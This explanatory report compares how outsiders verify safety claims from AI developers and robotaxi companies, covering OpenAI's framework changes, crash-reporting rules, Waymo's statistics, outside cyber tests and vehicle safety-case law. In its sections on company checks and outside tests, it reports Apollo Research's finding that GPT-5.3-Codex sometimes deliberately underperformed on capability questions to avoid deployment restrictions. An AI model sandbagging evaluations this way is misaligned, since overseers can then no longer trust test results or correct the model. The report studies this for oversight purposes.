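OpenAI had made a less noticed change on 15 April 2025, when it issued the edition of the Preparedness Framework that later applied to GPT-5.3-Codex. News coverage of that edition focused on persuasion. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its new criteria, which limit the framework to "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It planned to address persuasion in other ways, including by restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating misuse.

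OpenAI had removed a similar risk from its voluntary policy, but in May 2026 it included "harmful manipulation" as one of the four categories in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document written for regulators. The Midas Project could find no published tier for this and other categories. xAI uses the same term in its June 2026 framework and attributes it to a European Union code of practice.

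More important in the end, the revision also split up "Model Autonomy", which OpenAI had tracked as a single category. OpenAI kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category but moved long-range autonomy to a new list of "research categories". A tracked category has thresholds, and OpenAI tests for it before each major release. For a research category, OpenAI promised only to study the threat and develop ways to measure it.

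OpenAI said that the threat models for long-range autonomy were not yet mature enough for full tracking. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he strongly disliked the change, because autonomy was "emerging rapidly" and belonged at the top level. Ten months later, OpenAI's defense of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which the company still had no robust way to measure.

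The 2025 edition also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. The announcement requirement helps outsiders learn of such changes, but if OpenAI lowered a safeguard without announcing it, they would have to discover the change themselves.

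### What outside checks can detect

Comparing documents works best for failures that leave a visible gap or contradiction:

- **Missing publications.** The Midas Project could establish that the Astra system card had no risk tiers by reading it.
- **Missed dates.** A draft of xAI's framework promised an updated version within three months. According to AI Lab Watch, it took about six.
- **Mismatched ratings.** xAI published both its limit of 50 percent and the score of 71.9. OpenAI published both its High rating and the weakness of its internal monitoring.

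Careful readers can also catch unannounced edits. AI Lab Watch noticed that xAI had removed the name of an outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, from the Grok 4 model card without changing the "last updated" date. xAI kept the claim that third-party testing had found the model less skilled at hacking than a human professional.

Each of these checks relied on material the company chose to publish. If xAI had left the MASK score out of its model card, AI Lab Watch would have had no breach to report. The Midas Project's case would have been much weaker if OpenAI had not admitted that its monitoring was inadequate. This gives companies a reason to publish fewer numbers, and xAI's current framework contains no number that a future model could exceed.

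Outsiders mostly cannot judge the quality of a company's internal tests. xAI reported that Grok Code Fast 1 answered none of the harmful requests in the company's own refusal test, even when testers tried to trick it. On AgentHarm, a public test of malicious tasks that involve several steps, the model's answer rate was 17 percent. The tests differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only the first would think the model much safer than a reader who saw both. xAI did not report a result for its limit on restricted biology and chemistry questions, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the model had met it.

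Even an honest company can get a misleading test result. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities. In some cases, it reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A score lowered this way would still look consistent with OpenAI's safety framework.

Commitments are even harder to check for undisclosed models. OpenAI's disputed clause applies to use inside the company, which can begin before the public knows that a model exists. Until OpenAI publishes a system card, outsiders have no document to compare with the framework, and they may learn of the model only because something has gone wrong, as with the unreleased model in the Hugging Face intrusion.

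These cases also can't show how often companies keep their commitments, because watchdogs publish the breaches they find but rarely report that a company did what it promised. Breaches are easier to find when a company commits to specific numbers and dates, so the number of complaints against it partly reflects how specific its promises were.

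## How crash data and independent tests check company claims

Comparing a company's documents with each other can only catch problems in what it chose to publish. Crash reports and outside tests provide other evidence. For self-driving vehicles, that evidence is now good enough to test whether Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people do, but no other company publishes enough mileage for this comparison. Outside testers can show what an AI model can do, but nobody can yet calculate how often models cause harm.

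### What companies must report after a crash

NHTSA's Standing General Order applied to 106 named companies in May 2026. Some make driver-assistance systems that need an attentive person at the wheel, but the order requires more from companies with automated driving systems. Those companies must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, even if they have only an unconfirmed allegation.

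Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a crash if anyone died or went to a hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It has until the middle of the following month to report lesser crashes. The amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and relaxed several earlier rules:

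| | Before | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Minor crashes | Report any physical contact | Report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the company's vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Updates | At set intervals | When the company learns something materially new |
| Months without a crash | File a report anyway | No report |
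| Crashes involving two named companies | Both report | One reports, unless the other has different information |

NHTSA wanted to reduce paperwork and estimates that the yearly burden fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208. The damage threshold also brings the reports closer to what human drivers tell the police, but it makes trends harder to read. A company whose crash count fell in the second half of 2025 may only have stopped reporting light bumps from other cars.

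Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the written narrative. NHTSA also removes the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

Those exceptions cover much of what a reader of a VSSA would want to know. If a company writes that its cars stay off freeways, a freeway crash in the public file would contradict the claim, because the file lists the type of road even if the company withholds its own answer about the design domain. A claim about how the car behaves after its brakes fail is harder to check, because the details would be in the narrative. NHTSA tells companies to redact only what is truly confidential. But *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger,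 2026), an IIHS study, found that nearly all the narratives in the reports from 2021 to 2024 had something missing and some were blank.

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Several commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to add independent verification. The agency declined, arguing that verification would delay the reports and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints. That is sensible for a system meant to give early warning, but it leaves outsiders relying mainly on the threat of a penalty to keep the reports accurate.

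### Why a crash count needs mileage

From July 2021 to December 2024, Waymo vehicles had 89 crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police, Cruise vehicles had 50, and Zoox vehicles had 10, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). These counts can't show which company was safest without the number of miles each company drove. Zoox's rate would be 10 crashes per million miles if its vehicles had driven 1 million miles, but 0.5 if they had driven 20 million. The federal crash-reporting order does not require companies to report their mileage or fleet size.

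IIHS, which had already asked for exposure data alongside VSSAs, asked NHTSA in 2026 to add mileage to the order. NHTSA refused, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects and is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can request mileage when it opens an investigation.

NHTSA's argument works for defects, since a single crash can reveal one, but a city official can't tell from crash counts alone whether robotaxis are safer than the traffic they replace. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports of automated driving crashes a year, and without mileage, an increase could mean worse driving or just more cars. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will give it another opportunity to require companies to report mileage.

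California has collected more data than the federal government, and for longer. Since 2014, companies testing self-driving cars there have had to file a form called OL 316 after any collision that causes injury or property damage, however slight. The state has also collected yearly reports from companies with testing permits on how many miles their test cars drove in autonomous mode and how often the system disengaged and a person took over.

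Each of these records has known weaknesses. The collision forms include many scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, so comparing them directly with police data makes self-driving cars look worse than they are. The forms also lack detail. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) note in *My Precious Crash Data* that government crash data often omit what engineers would need to work out why a crash happened. The testing reports count only test miles, so their mileage is the wrong figure for calculating a commercial service's crash rate.

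Disengagements are the hardest to interpret. One company might tell its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy and record 100 disengagements in 100,000 miles. Another might tell its drivers to wait until a crash seems likely and record 10 over the same distance. The second company would have the better number, but its test program may well be more dangerous. A company can also improve its figure by testing on empty suburban roads.

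### How many miles a safety claim takes

A company needs a great deal of driving to support a claim about rare events, even if its mileage records are perfect. Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rn*). That chance is 5 percent when *rn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, the chance of at least one death would have been more than 95 percent.

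In 2013 the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a fleet is no worse than that:

3 ÷ *n* = 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000, so *n* ≈ 275 million miles

That figure assumes no deaths. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. Deaths count regardless of who caused them, so a death caused by a speeding driver who hit one of the fleet's cars would also raise the requirement.

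Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Even if nobody had died in any crash involving them, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, slightly too high to meet the target.

The choice of human crash rate for comparison is also debatable. The national average includes long stretches of rural interstate, while robotaxis have mostly driven in cities. In the IIHS study, human drivers in Waymo's cities, excluding freeways, were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. A fleet with no fatal crashes would need to drive about 136 million miles to show that it matches that rate, half the distance needed for the national average. Waymo had no fatal crashes during the study period, when its cars drove about 50 million miles. That record up to 2024 was weak evidence about deaths, because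 human drivers would have averaged about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, with roughly a one-in-three chance of having none.

These calculations also assume that the product stays the same. A company that takes five years to drive 275 million miles will have changed its software many times, so its record will cover many versions, most of which it no longer uses.

Injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so it takes fewer miles to compare a fleet with human drivers. IIHS measured a human rate of 1.49 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, about 2 million miles without an injury crash would be good evidence that a fleet has a lower rate than human drivers. This is why the best evidence on driverless cars concerns injuries.

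### Waymo's analysis of 271 million miles

Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Through June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. Waymo estimates the rate for human drivers in the same areas at 3.77, so its cars were in 82 percent fewer of these crashes, or 841 fewer over the distance they drove. It also reports 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

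Waymo releases much more than these headline figures, and an outsider can rebuild a good part of the analysis:

| Part of the analysis | Can an outsider reproduce it? |
|---|---|
| Number of crashes | Yes. Waymo lists the federal report number for each crash and how it classified it |
| Serious injuries | Mostly. Waymo uses police reports, which researchers can also request |
| Miles driven | No. Waymo publishes totals by city, but they come from its own records |
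| Human crash rate for each city | Yes, from state crash records and public mileage estimates |
| Adjustment for where Waymo drives | The arithmetic, yes, but it relies on Waymo's own map of its mileage |
| Adjustment for injury crashes that people don't report | Yes, but the 32 percent figure is a national estimate |

Waymo employees developed the methods. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, applies them to the company's first 56.7 million miles. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), by a team of five Waymo employees, has since calculated separate human crash rates for freeways from police and mileage data. The researchers' ties to Waymo are a reason to check their choices, and the public data make that possible.

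Nobody outside Waymo can audit its mileage, but the company would have had to exaggerate it enormously to explain why its injury rate is lower than that of human drivers. The two rates would be equal only if Waymo's cars had driven about 48 million miles instead of 271 million. Hiding crashes would be just as hard, since Waymo would have had to conceal more than 800 injury crashes from a regulator that reads police reports and the news.

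A smaller gap in the data comes from the counting rules, which could make Waymo's injury count since June 2025 slightly low. Waymo states that it must report every crash in which someone alleges an injury, but the text of the 2025 order is narrower. For example, the order does not appear to require a report if another driver bumps a stopped Waymo, causes less than $1,000 of damage and leaves a passenger with a sore neck but no need for a hospital. Such crashes are probably rare, and Waymo may report them anyway.

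### How the choice of benchmark changes the result

The estimate of the human crash rate matters more than any of this. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported to the police, so it raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 percent to about 74 percent.

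The adjustment for location can have a larger effect. If people in a city have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, the city's average is 3.5. A robotaxi service that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with 6.5 instead. This correction is fair in principle, because taxis on crowded streets shouldn't be compared with commuters in quiet suburbs. But the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the map and how good the local data are.

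Reasonable benchmarks for human drivers can differ widely, as they do in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27 in their IIHS study. They did not correct for unreported crashes or weight the data by where Waymo drives, and they included Oakland and other parts of the Bay Area where Waymo wasn't operating. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90 percent lower than its own human benchmark and 47 percent lower than the IIHS one. The IIHS comparison understates Waymo's advantage because it counts every Waymo crash with a reported injury but only the human crashes reported to police. Waymo has a lower rate under both benchmarks, but the size of the difference is much less certain than the 90 percent figure suggests.

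IIHS researchers handled the reporting problem differently. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from several companies and merged duplicates to get 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't real crashes, such as a parking gate touching a car. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. The answer was yes for 22 percent, including 64 crashes involving Waymo cars with no human driver.

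On that basis, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Researchers funded by car insurers used a different method and studied a different period, yet their injury figure is almost identical to Waymo's own, which is the best reason to believe the general finding. However, they still had to use Waymo's mileage, and their test involved a lot of judgment, especially where a narrative was partly blacked out.

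The study's results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, though Waymo had driven very little there. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which lowers the injury rate because nobody was inside to be hurt. The study found only three crashes with cyclists, far too few for a comparison with human drivers. Waymo now has over five times the mileage and reports 86 percent fewer cyclist injury crashes, a claim that nobody could have tested in 2024.

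An earlier study was much less favorable. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former NHTSA safety adviser, compared crash rates in California from late 2021 to late 2023, according to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025). She put Waymo at about 10 crashes per million miles, Cruise at up to 30 and Zoox at up to 40. The average human driver had 2.24, and drivers for services like Uber had nearly 14. By these figures, Waymo crashed more than four times as often as the average driver but somewhat less often than ride-hail drivers.

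Much of the difference from the IIHS result could come from minor contacts. If Cummings counted every crash the companies reported, and only 22 percent were serious enough for a person to report, Waymo's rate would fall to about 2.2, about the same as the average driver's. She also had data from far fewer miles and did not consider the crash rates statistically reliable.

Cummings was more interested in what caused the crashes. Nearly half were rear-end collisions, about twice the share among human drivers, and she suspected that the cars were braking for objects that weren't there. IIHS later found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often per mile than they did human-driven cars, although the sample was too small to rule out that the true rates were the same. Both findings can be true, because if a car rarely causes crashes, being hit from behind will make up a large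 share of the few it has. But a low overall rate doesn't prove that the braking problem is harmless, particularly for the heavy trucks that worried Cummings.

All of this evidence applies only to claims about Waymo. It doesn't support another company's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers, even if that company uses similar sensors and describes similar procedures in its VSSA.

### Testing a car without waiting for crashes

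A company whose cars have driven few miles could ask someone else to test their driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), published in October, reports results from a two-part test that Liu, Wang and colleagues designed for this purpose at the University of Michigan.

The first part resembles a driving exam. It covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, turning left across traffic and reacting to a pedestrian who crosses outside a crosswalk. The researchers used recordings of real traffic to set the difficulty. For a cut-in, for example, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision and compared that with how hard people brake in that situation. The car runs each case three times, and it fails the skill if it collides even once.

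The second part estimates a crash rate by simulating whole trips. Crashes are so rare that simulating ordinary traffic would take almost as long as real driving. The researchers therefore make other road users do dangerous things more often than they really would, then correct for this when counting crashes. If a certain dangerous swerve happens once in 10,000 encounters on real roads and once in 10 in the simulation, each crash it causes counts as one-thousandth of a crash. Before testing anything, they checked the crash rate in their model of normal human traffic against Michigan's records. The model produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records.

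They then tested Autoware, a free, open-source driving system. It passed the tests for 6 of the 14 skills. It hit the pedestrian outside the crosswalk in 79 percent of cases, a situation that Uber had not designed its system to handle before the Tempe crash. Its estimated crash rate was one per 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also showed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

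A result like this, with the skill tested, the number of cases and how often the car failed, would be far more useful to a state official than a VSSA that says the company tests rigorously. But the researchers chose Autoware because anyone can use it, and they acknowledge that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. The only commercial product they tested was a Tesla with the company's driver-assistance software, which passed both skills they tried on a track. Testing a robotaxi would take the company's help, unless a regulator made testing a condition of a permit.

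Companies may not want to share their crash data. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work with crash and near-crash data at self-driving companies and asked why so little of it gets out. The main reason was competition rather than technical difficulty. The interviewees regarded knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage, because engineers improve the software using well-chosen sets of dangerous moments, which are expensive to find and label. A competitor could also learn from the data how the company builds its systems. Sharing was politically difficult even between teams in the same company.

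Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these views are. The reasoning is a plausible explanation for why a company might guard its sensor recordings, but a much weaker one for withholding its monthly mileage, which teaches competitors almost nothing about building a better car. Waymo has published its mileage for years and remains the largest American robotaxi operator. The researchers suggest sharing dangerous situations as simulated scenes, without the original recordings, or letting universities hold the data. Either might work for research, but outsiders would still need crash counts and mileage to check a safety claim.

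### Outside tests of AI models

AI models have no crash reports, so checking company claims about them depends mostly on tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models for dangerous abilities. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models performed against the institute's hardest simulated company network.

Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy contains no deliberate weakness for the model to find. Its designers worked out how an attacker might get in and had the security design reviewed, as *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest attack took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according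 to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 percent on this network.

OpenAI had rated both models Critical for cybersecurity, and the institute says its result supports that rating. Outsiders therefore no longer have to take this rating on trust. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organizations to reassess their resilience now.

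The test can confirm only so much because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That was the right way to measure ability, but the result therefore supports only OpenAI's claim about the threshold and does not show whether its safeguards work.

Outside tests can also confirm a high rating more easily than a low one. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have had too little time or poor instructions, or it may have held back, as Apollo Research found GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did. Tests therefore prove least when a company says its model is below a threshold, although that is where they would be most valuable, because the claim lets the company release the model with fewer safeguards.

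### Tests depend on access

The institute ran this test on versions of the models without safeguards, which only OpenAI could provide. Unless a law requires an audit, a company can refuse testers access, limit it to a few days, or give them a different version from the one it releases. Readers of the results should therefore check which version was tested, how long testers had access and whether the company could veto publication.

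The institute has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI and expects to test other companies' models later. These results don't show that OpenAI's models are the most dangerous, or that others are safe. OpenAI is the company whose claim outsiders can check, and holding that against it would be unreasonable.

Models with downloadable weights are an exception, because testers can run them without the developer's permission. The AI Security Institute has used such tests to estimate how far these models trail the leading ones at hacking. In 2025 it estimated a gap of 6 to 10 months from internal evaluations, and it later found a smaller one. Much as with Autoware, outsiders can test open systems most thoroughly, but the most capable systems belong to companies that control access.

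### What an AI crash rate would need

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes the institute's work as "controlled tests, not real-world use". For vehicles, researchers can compare test results with what happens on the road. Making the same comparison for AI would require three things that the field doesn't have.

AI companies have no agreed way to count harms. For self-driving cars, the Standing General Order defines a crash, sets a damage threshold and lists the injuries that count, but AI companies choose for themselves what to call an incident. If one company counts every time an agent works around a restriction and another counts only break-ins at other organizations, their totals can't be compared. Some harms would also be hard to trace to a model, such as a fraud that someone planned with its help.

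Comparing incident rates also requires a common denominator. Miles work reasonably well for cars, since a longer drive means more chances to crash. For AI, the options include users, conversations, agent runs and hours of work, and the choice can change which company looks safer. Suppose one company has 20 incidents in 10 million agent runs that last a minute each, and another has 20 incidents in 1 million runs that last an hour each. The first company's rate is a tenth of the second's per run but six times the second's per hour. Companies would have to publish both rates before anyone could debate which is the better measure.

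Under the 3/*n* rule, a clean record would also prove little about the catastrophes that frameworks mainly address. If a service had handled a billion conversations without contributing to a catastrophe, the upper bound on the rate would still be three per billion. A company that handles a billion conversations a day could not use that record to rule out three catastrophes a day. Frameworks therefore rely on tests of ability, and the quality of those tests matters much more than it does for a robotaxi fleet with a long record.

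AI also lacks a human baseline. The closest thing to one is a measure of task length. Testers estimate how long a human expert would need for a cybersecurity task, then find the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of tasks that models could finish 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, its estimate was 8 months. This method compares a model's skill with a person's but doesn't measure conduct. To judge an AI agent the way IIHS judged Waymo's cars, researchers would need to know how often human employees with the same access ignore a restriction, switch off monitoring or break into someone else's system.

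## Vehicle rules that require evidence behind safety claims

Crash data can test a safety claim only after a company's cars have driven a great many miles. A regulator deciding whether to let a driverless car onto the road needs evidence before then. California, the European Union, Britain and the United Nations have written rules that require companies to supply it. Most of these rules rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument that a product is safe. Some companies already mention safety cases in their VSSAs.

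### How a safety case works

Nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms had safety cases long before self-driving cars did. For automated vehicles, the main American reference is UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the safety organization UL first published in 2020. It lists the topics a safety case has to cover and leaves each company to argue that its own design deals with them. It does not set a required stopping distance or crash rate.

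Suppose a company wants to show that its robotaxi stops for pedestrians at night:

1. **Claim.** At night, on wet or dry city streets and at speeds up to 35 mph, the car stops before it reaches an adult crossing the road at least 200 feet ahead. Without those figures, no test could contradict the claim.
2. **Argument.** The company explains why the claim follows from smaller ones. At 35 mph the car covers 51 feet a second. If the software takes half a second to react, the car travels 26 feet before it starts to brake. If the brakes then reduce its speed by 12 feet per second every second on a wet road, it needs another 110 feet to stop. So the claim holds if the sensors recognize the person from at least 136 feet away and the brakes perform as stated.
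3. **Evidence.** Test records show how far away the sensors recognized dummies in dark clothing and how quickly the car slowed on wet asphalt. The number of tests matters too. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 night runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 1 percent.
4. **Independent assessment.** Someone who did not build the car looks for holes. Did the dummies include a person pushing a bicycle, whom Uber's software never recognized as a pedestrian in Tempe? Did the company run the tests on the software it now uses?

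UL 4600 also expects companies to track safety performance indicators, measurements that would show that a claim in the safety case is failing. One indicator here could be the distance at which cars in service first recognize pedestrians at night. If that distance is often only 120 feet, the argument no longer holds on wet roads, and the company can find this out before a car hits anyone.

An assessor using UL 4600 judges whether the safety case is complete and well argued. This does not establish that the car is safe, because a well-argued case can still depend on a bad assumption.

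### California's permit rules

Companies already needed a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars in the state. On 28 April 2026, California adopted much stricter requirements, which the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial driverless service. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

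Meeting those minimums proves little by itself. A robotaxi company that drove 100,000 test miles without an injury crash could still have a true rate of up to 30 injury crashes per million miles, about 20 times the human rate that IIHS measured. The permit decision therefore depends heavily on the safety case.

California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft close to the final text, lists 14 subjects that the case must cover. Several match the elements of a VSSA, but the draft requires details that a VSSA can leave out. A company whose remote staff advise its cars must give the average and maximum communication delay between them, and describe how it verified that its operations can cope with those delays. The case must also explain how a company manages safety risks, with examples of incidents it detected and how it responded. NHTSA's 12 elements did not include safety management.

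Companies must explain to the DMV how their evidence supports the safety case but need not submit all of it, because it may be "highly technical and voluminous", according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). In the pedestrian example, officials might read that the company ran 300 night tests without seeing any of the test records. The section on system design covers only "non-proprietary aspects". The DMV can ask for more and consult outside experts. Its $3,275 application fee would pay for very little expert review, though the DMV may have other money for this.

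The DMV prescribes no particular standard, because it accepts that no single one covers automated driving. Instead, each company must say which standards and methods it used. In 2020, NHTSA cited a similar lack of agreement as a reason not to evaluate self-assessments at all. The law firm Covington recounts in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the DMV rejected some commenters' objection that California's demands go further than UL 4600's definition of a safety case. The firm also points out that the regulations never define "unreasonable risk," though the DMV must find none before it grants a commercial permit.

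In California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the rule for commercial service requires whoever completes a report to sign it under penalty of perjury. The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit on 30 days' notice if a company submitted incorrect or misleading information, and immediately if the company misrepresented the safety of its driving system.

The rules on updates are weaker. A company needs a new approval, with an updated safety case, before it makes any of seven changes:

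- a different level of automation;
- a new type of road;
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher;
- a new area;
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on driving in fog;
- a new make or model of vehicle;
- different days or hours of operation.

New driving software is not on the list, even though it can change how the car behaves everywhere. The DMV had proposed requiring companies to submit a revised safety case within 10 business days of modifying it, but dropped the idea after commenters said it was unclear which changes were "material". The DMV can still request an updated description, but it first has to know there is a reason to ask. Permits do not expire, so a company that held one before the new rules appears to have to submit a safety case only when it applies for one of the seven changes or when the DMV asks.

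The VSSA has lost its small formal role in the process. Since 2018, California's rules had required companies that published a safety assessment to give the DMV a copy. A marked-up version of the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* shows that requirement deleted.

### Type approval in the European Union

American carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards. In the EU, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The European Commission extended this system to driverless vehicles in August 2022 with Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The regulation covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a set route between two hubs, or into a parking space.

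The manufacturer documents its design, its hazard analysis and the conditions in which the vehicle can operate. The authority, usually working with a testing organization called a technical service, audits the company's safety management, examines the documents and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. Testers can put their own dummy in front of the car at night, for example, so they don't have to rely on the manufacturer's account of how the car performed.

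The manufacturer must also report safety problems that arise in service and tell the authority about changes to the approved design. If a manufacturer makes false declarations, the authority can withdraw the approval and national penalties apply. The Commission can separately fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules.

### The United Nations regulation

A UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, identifies it as UN Regulation 185. UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers must run an audited safety management system throughout the product's life and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible.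 Under the second requirement, an assessor would at least have to examine whether a simulator like Zoox's is credible.

Japan's representative told the forum in March that the UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with pass marks, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but it depends heavily on how well assessors do their job. Under the January draft, the system had to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Assessors will have to decide what such a driver would have done in each situation. GlobalAutoRegs also lists draft guidance that explains the safety case requirements and which events manufacturers must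 report.

Countries that apply a UN regulation generally accept one another's approvals, so people in one country may depend on an assessor in another. For countries outside that system, such as the United States, the forum prepared a parallel text with similar demands, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country has to put that text into effect through its own rulemaking. The text therefore places no duty on an American company until NHTSA acts.

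### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but the government still had to write most of the detailed rules. In 2025 it said it aimed to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, the transport secretary authorizes a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally and a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. The government must also publish safety principles, which must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

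Britain has the toughest rules against dishonesty. The Act makes it a crime to give false information relevant to a vehicle's safety, or to withhold such information when the law requires it. A more serious version of the offense applies when someone dies or is seriously injured. The ban on withholding matters because a company can mislead officials without writing anything untrue, as Cruise did in its crash reports.

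### Bills in Congress

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would make a safety case a federal requirement. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A law can require companies to submit safety documents without requiring the regulator to check them. In September 2017, the same month NHTSA introduced the VSSA, the House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act. It would have required companies to send certified safety assessments to NHTSA, but it also would have barred the agency from making them wait for a review before deploying vehicles. The Senate never passed its own version.

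A new federal law could also displace California's rules. Covington reports that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn or negate the state's regulations, and that the California Teamsters, a labor union, have vowed legal action. If Congress blocked state permit rules and did not require NHTSA to review the safety cases it receives, regulators would have less evidence than California can demand now.

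| Regime | Who receives the evidence | Who checks it | What the public sees | What triggers an update | If a statement is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSSA | Nobody; NHTSA links to the document | Nobody | The whole document | Nothing | No specific penalty |
| California, 2026 | DMV | DMV, with outside experts if it wishes | A notice before driverless approval, but no automatic access to the safety case | Seven listed changes, or a DMV request | Perjury; loss or restriction of the permit |
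| EU 2022/1426 | A national approval authority | The authority and a technical service | Little beyond the approval | Changes to the approved design | Withdrawal of approval; fines |
| UK Act of 2024, not fully in force | The transport secretary | Government agencies | A register of authorizations and reports on general performance | Mostly left to detailed rules | Criminal prosecution; loss of authorization |
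| UN Regulation 185 | The approval authority of a country that applies it | That authority and its technical service | Depends on the country | Changes to the approved design | Withdrawal of approval; other penalties depend on the country |
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill | NHTSA | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

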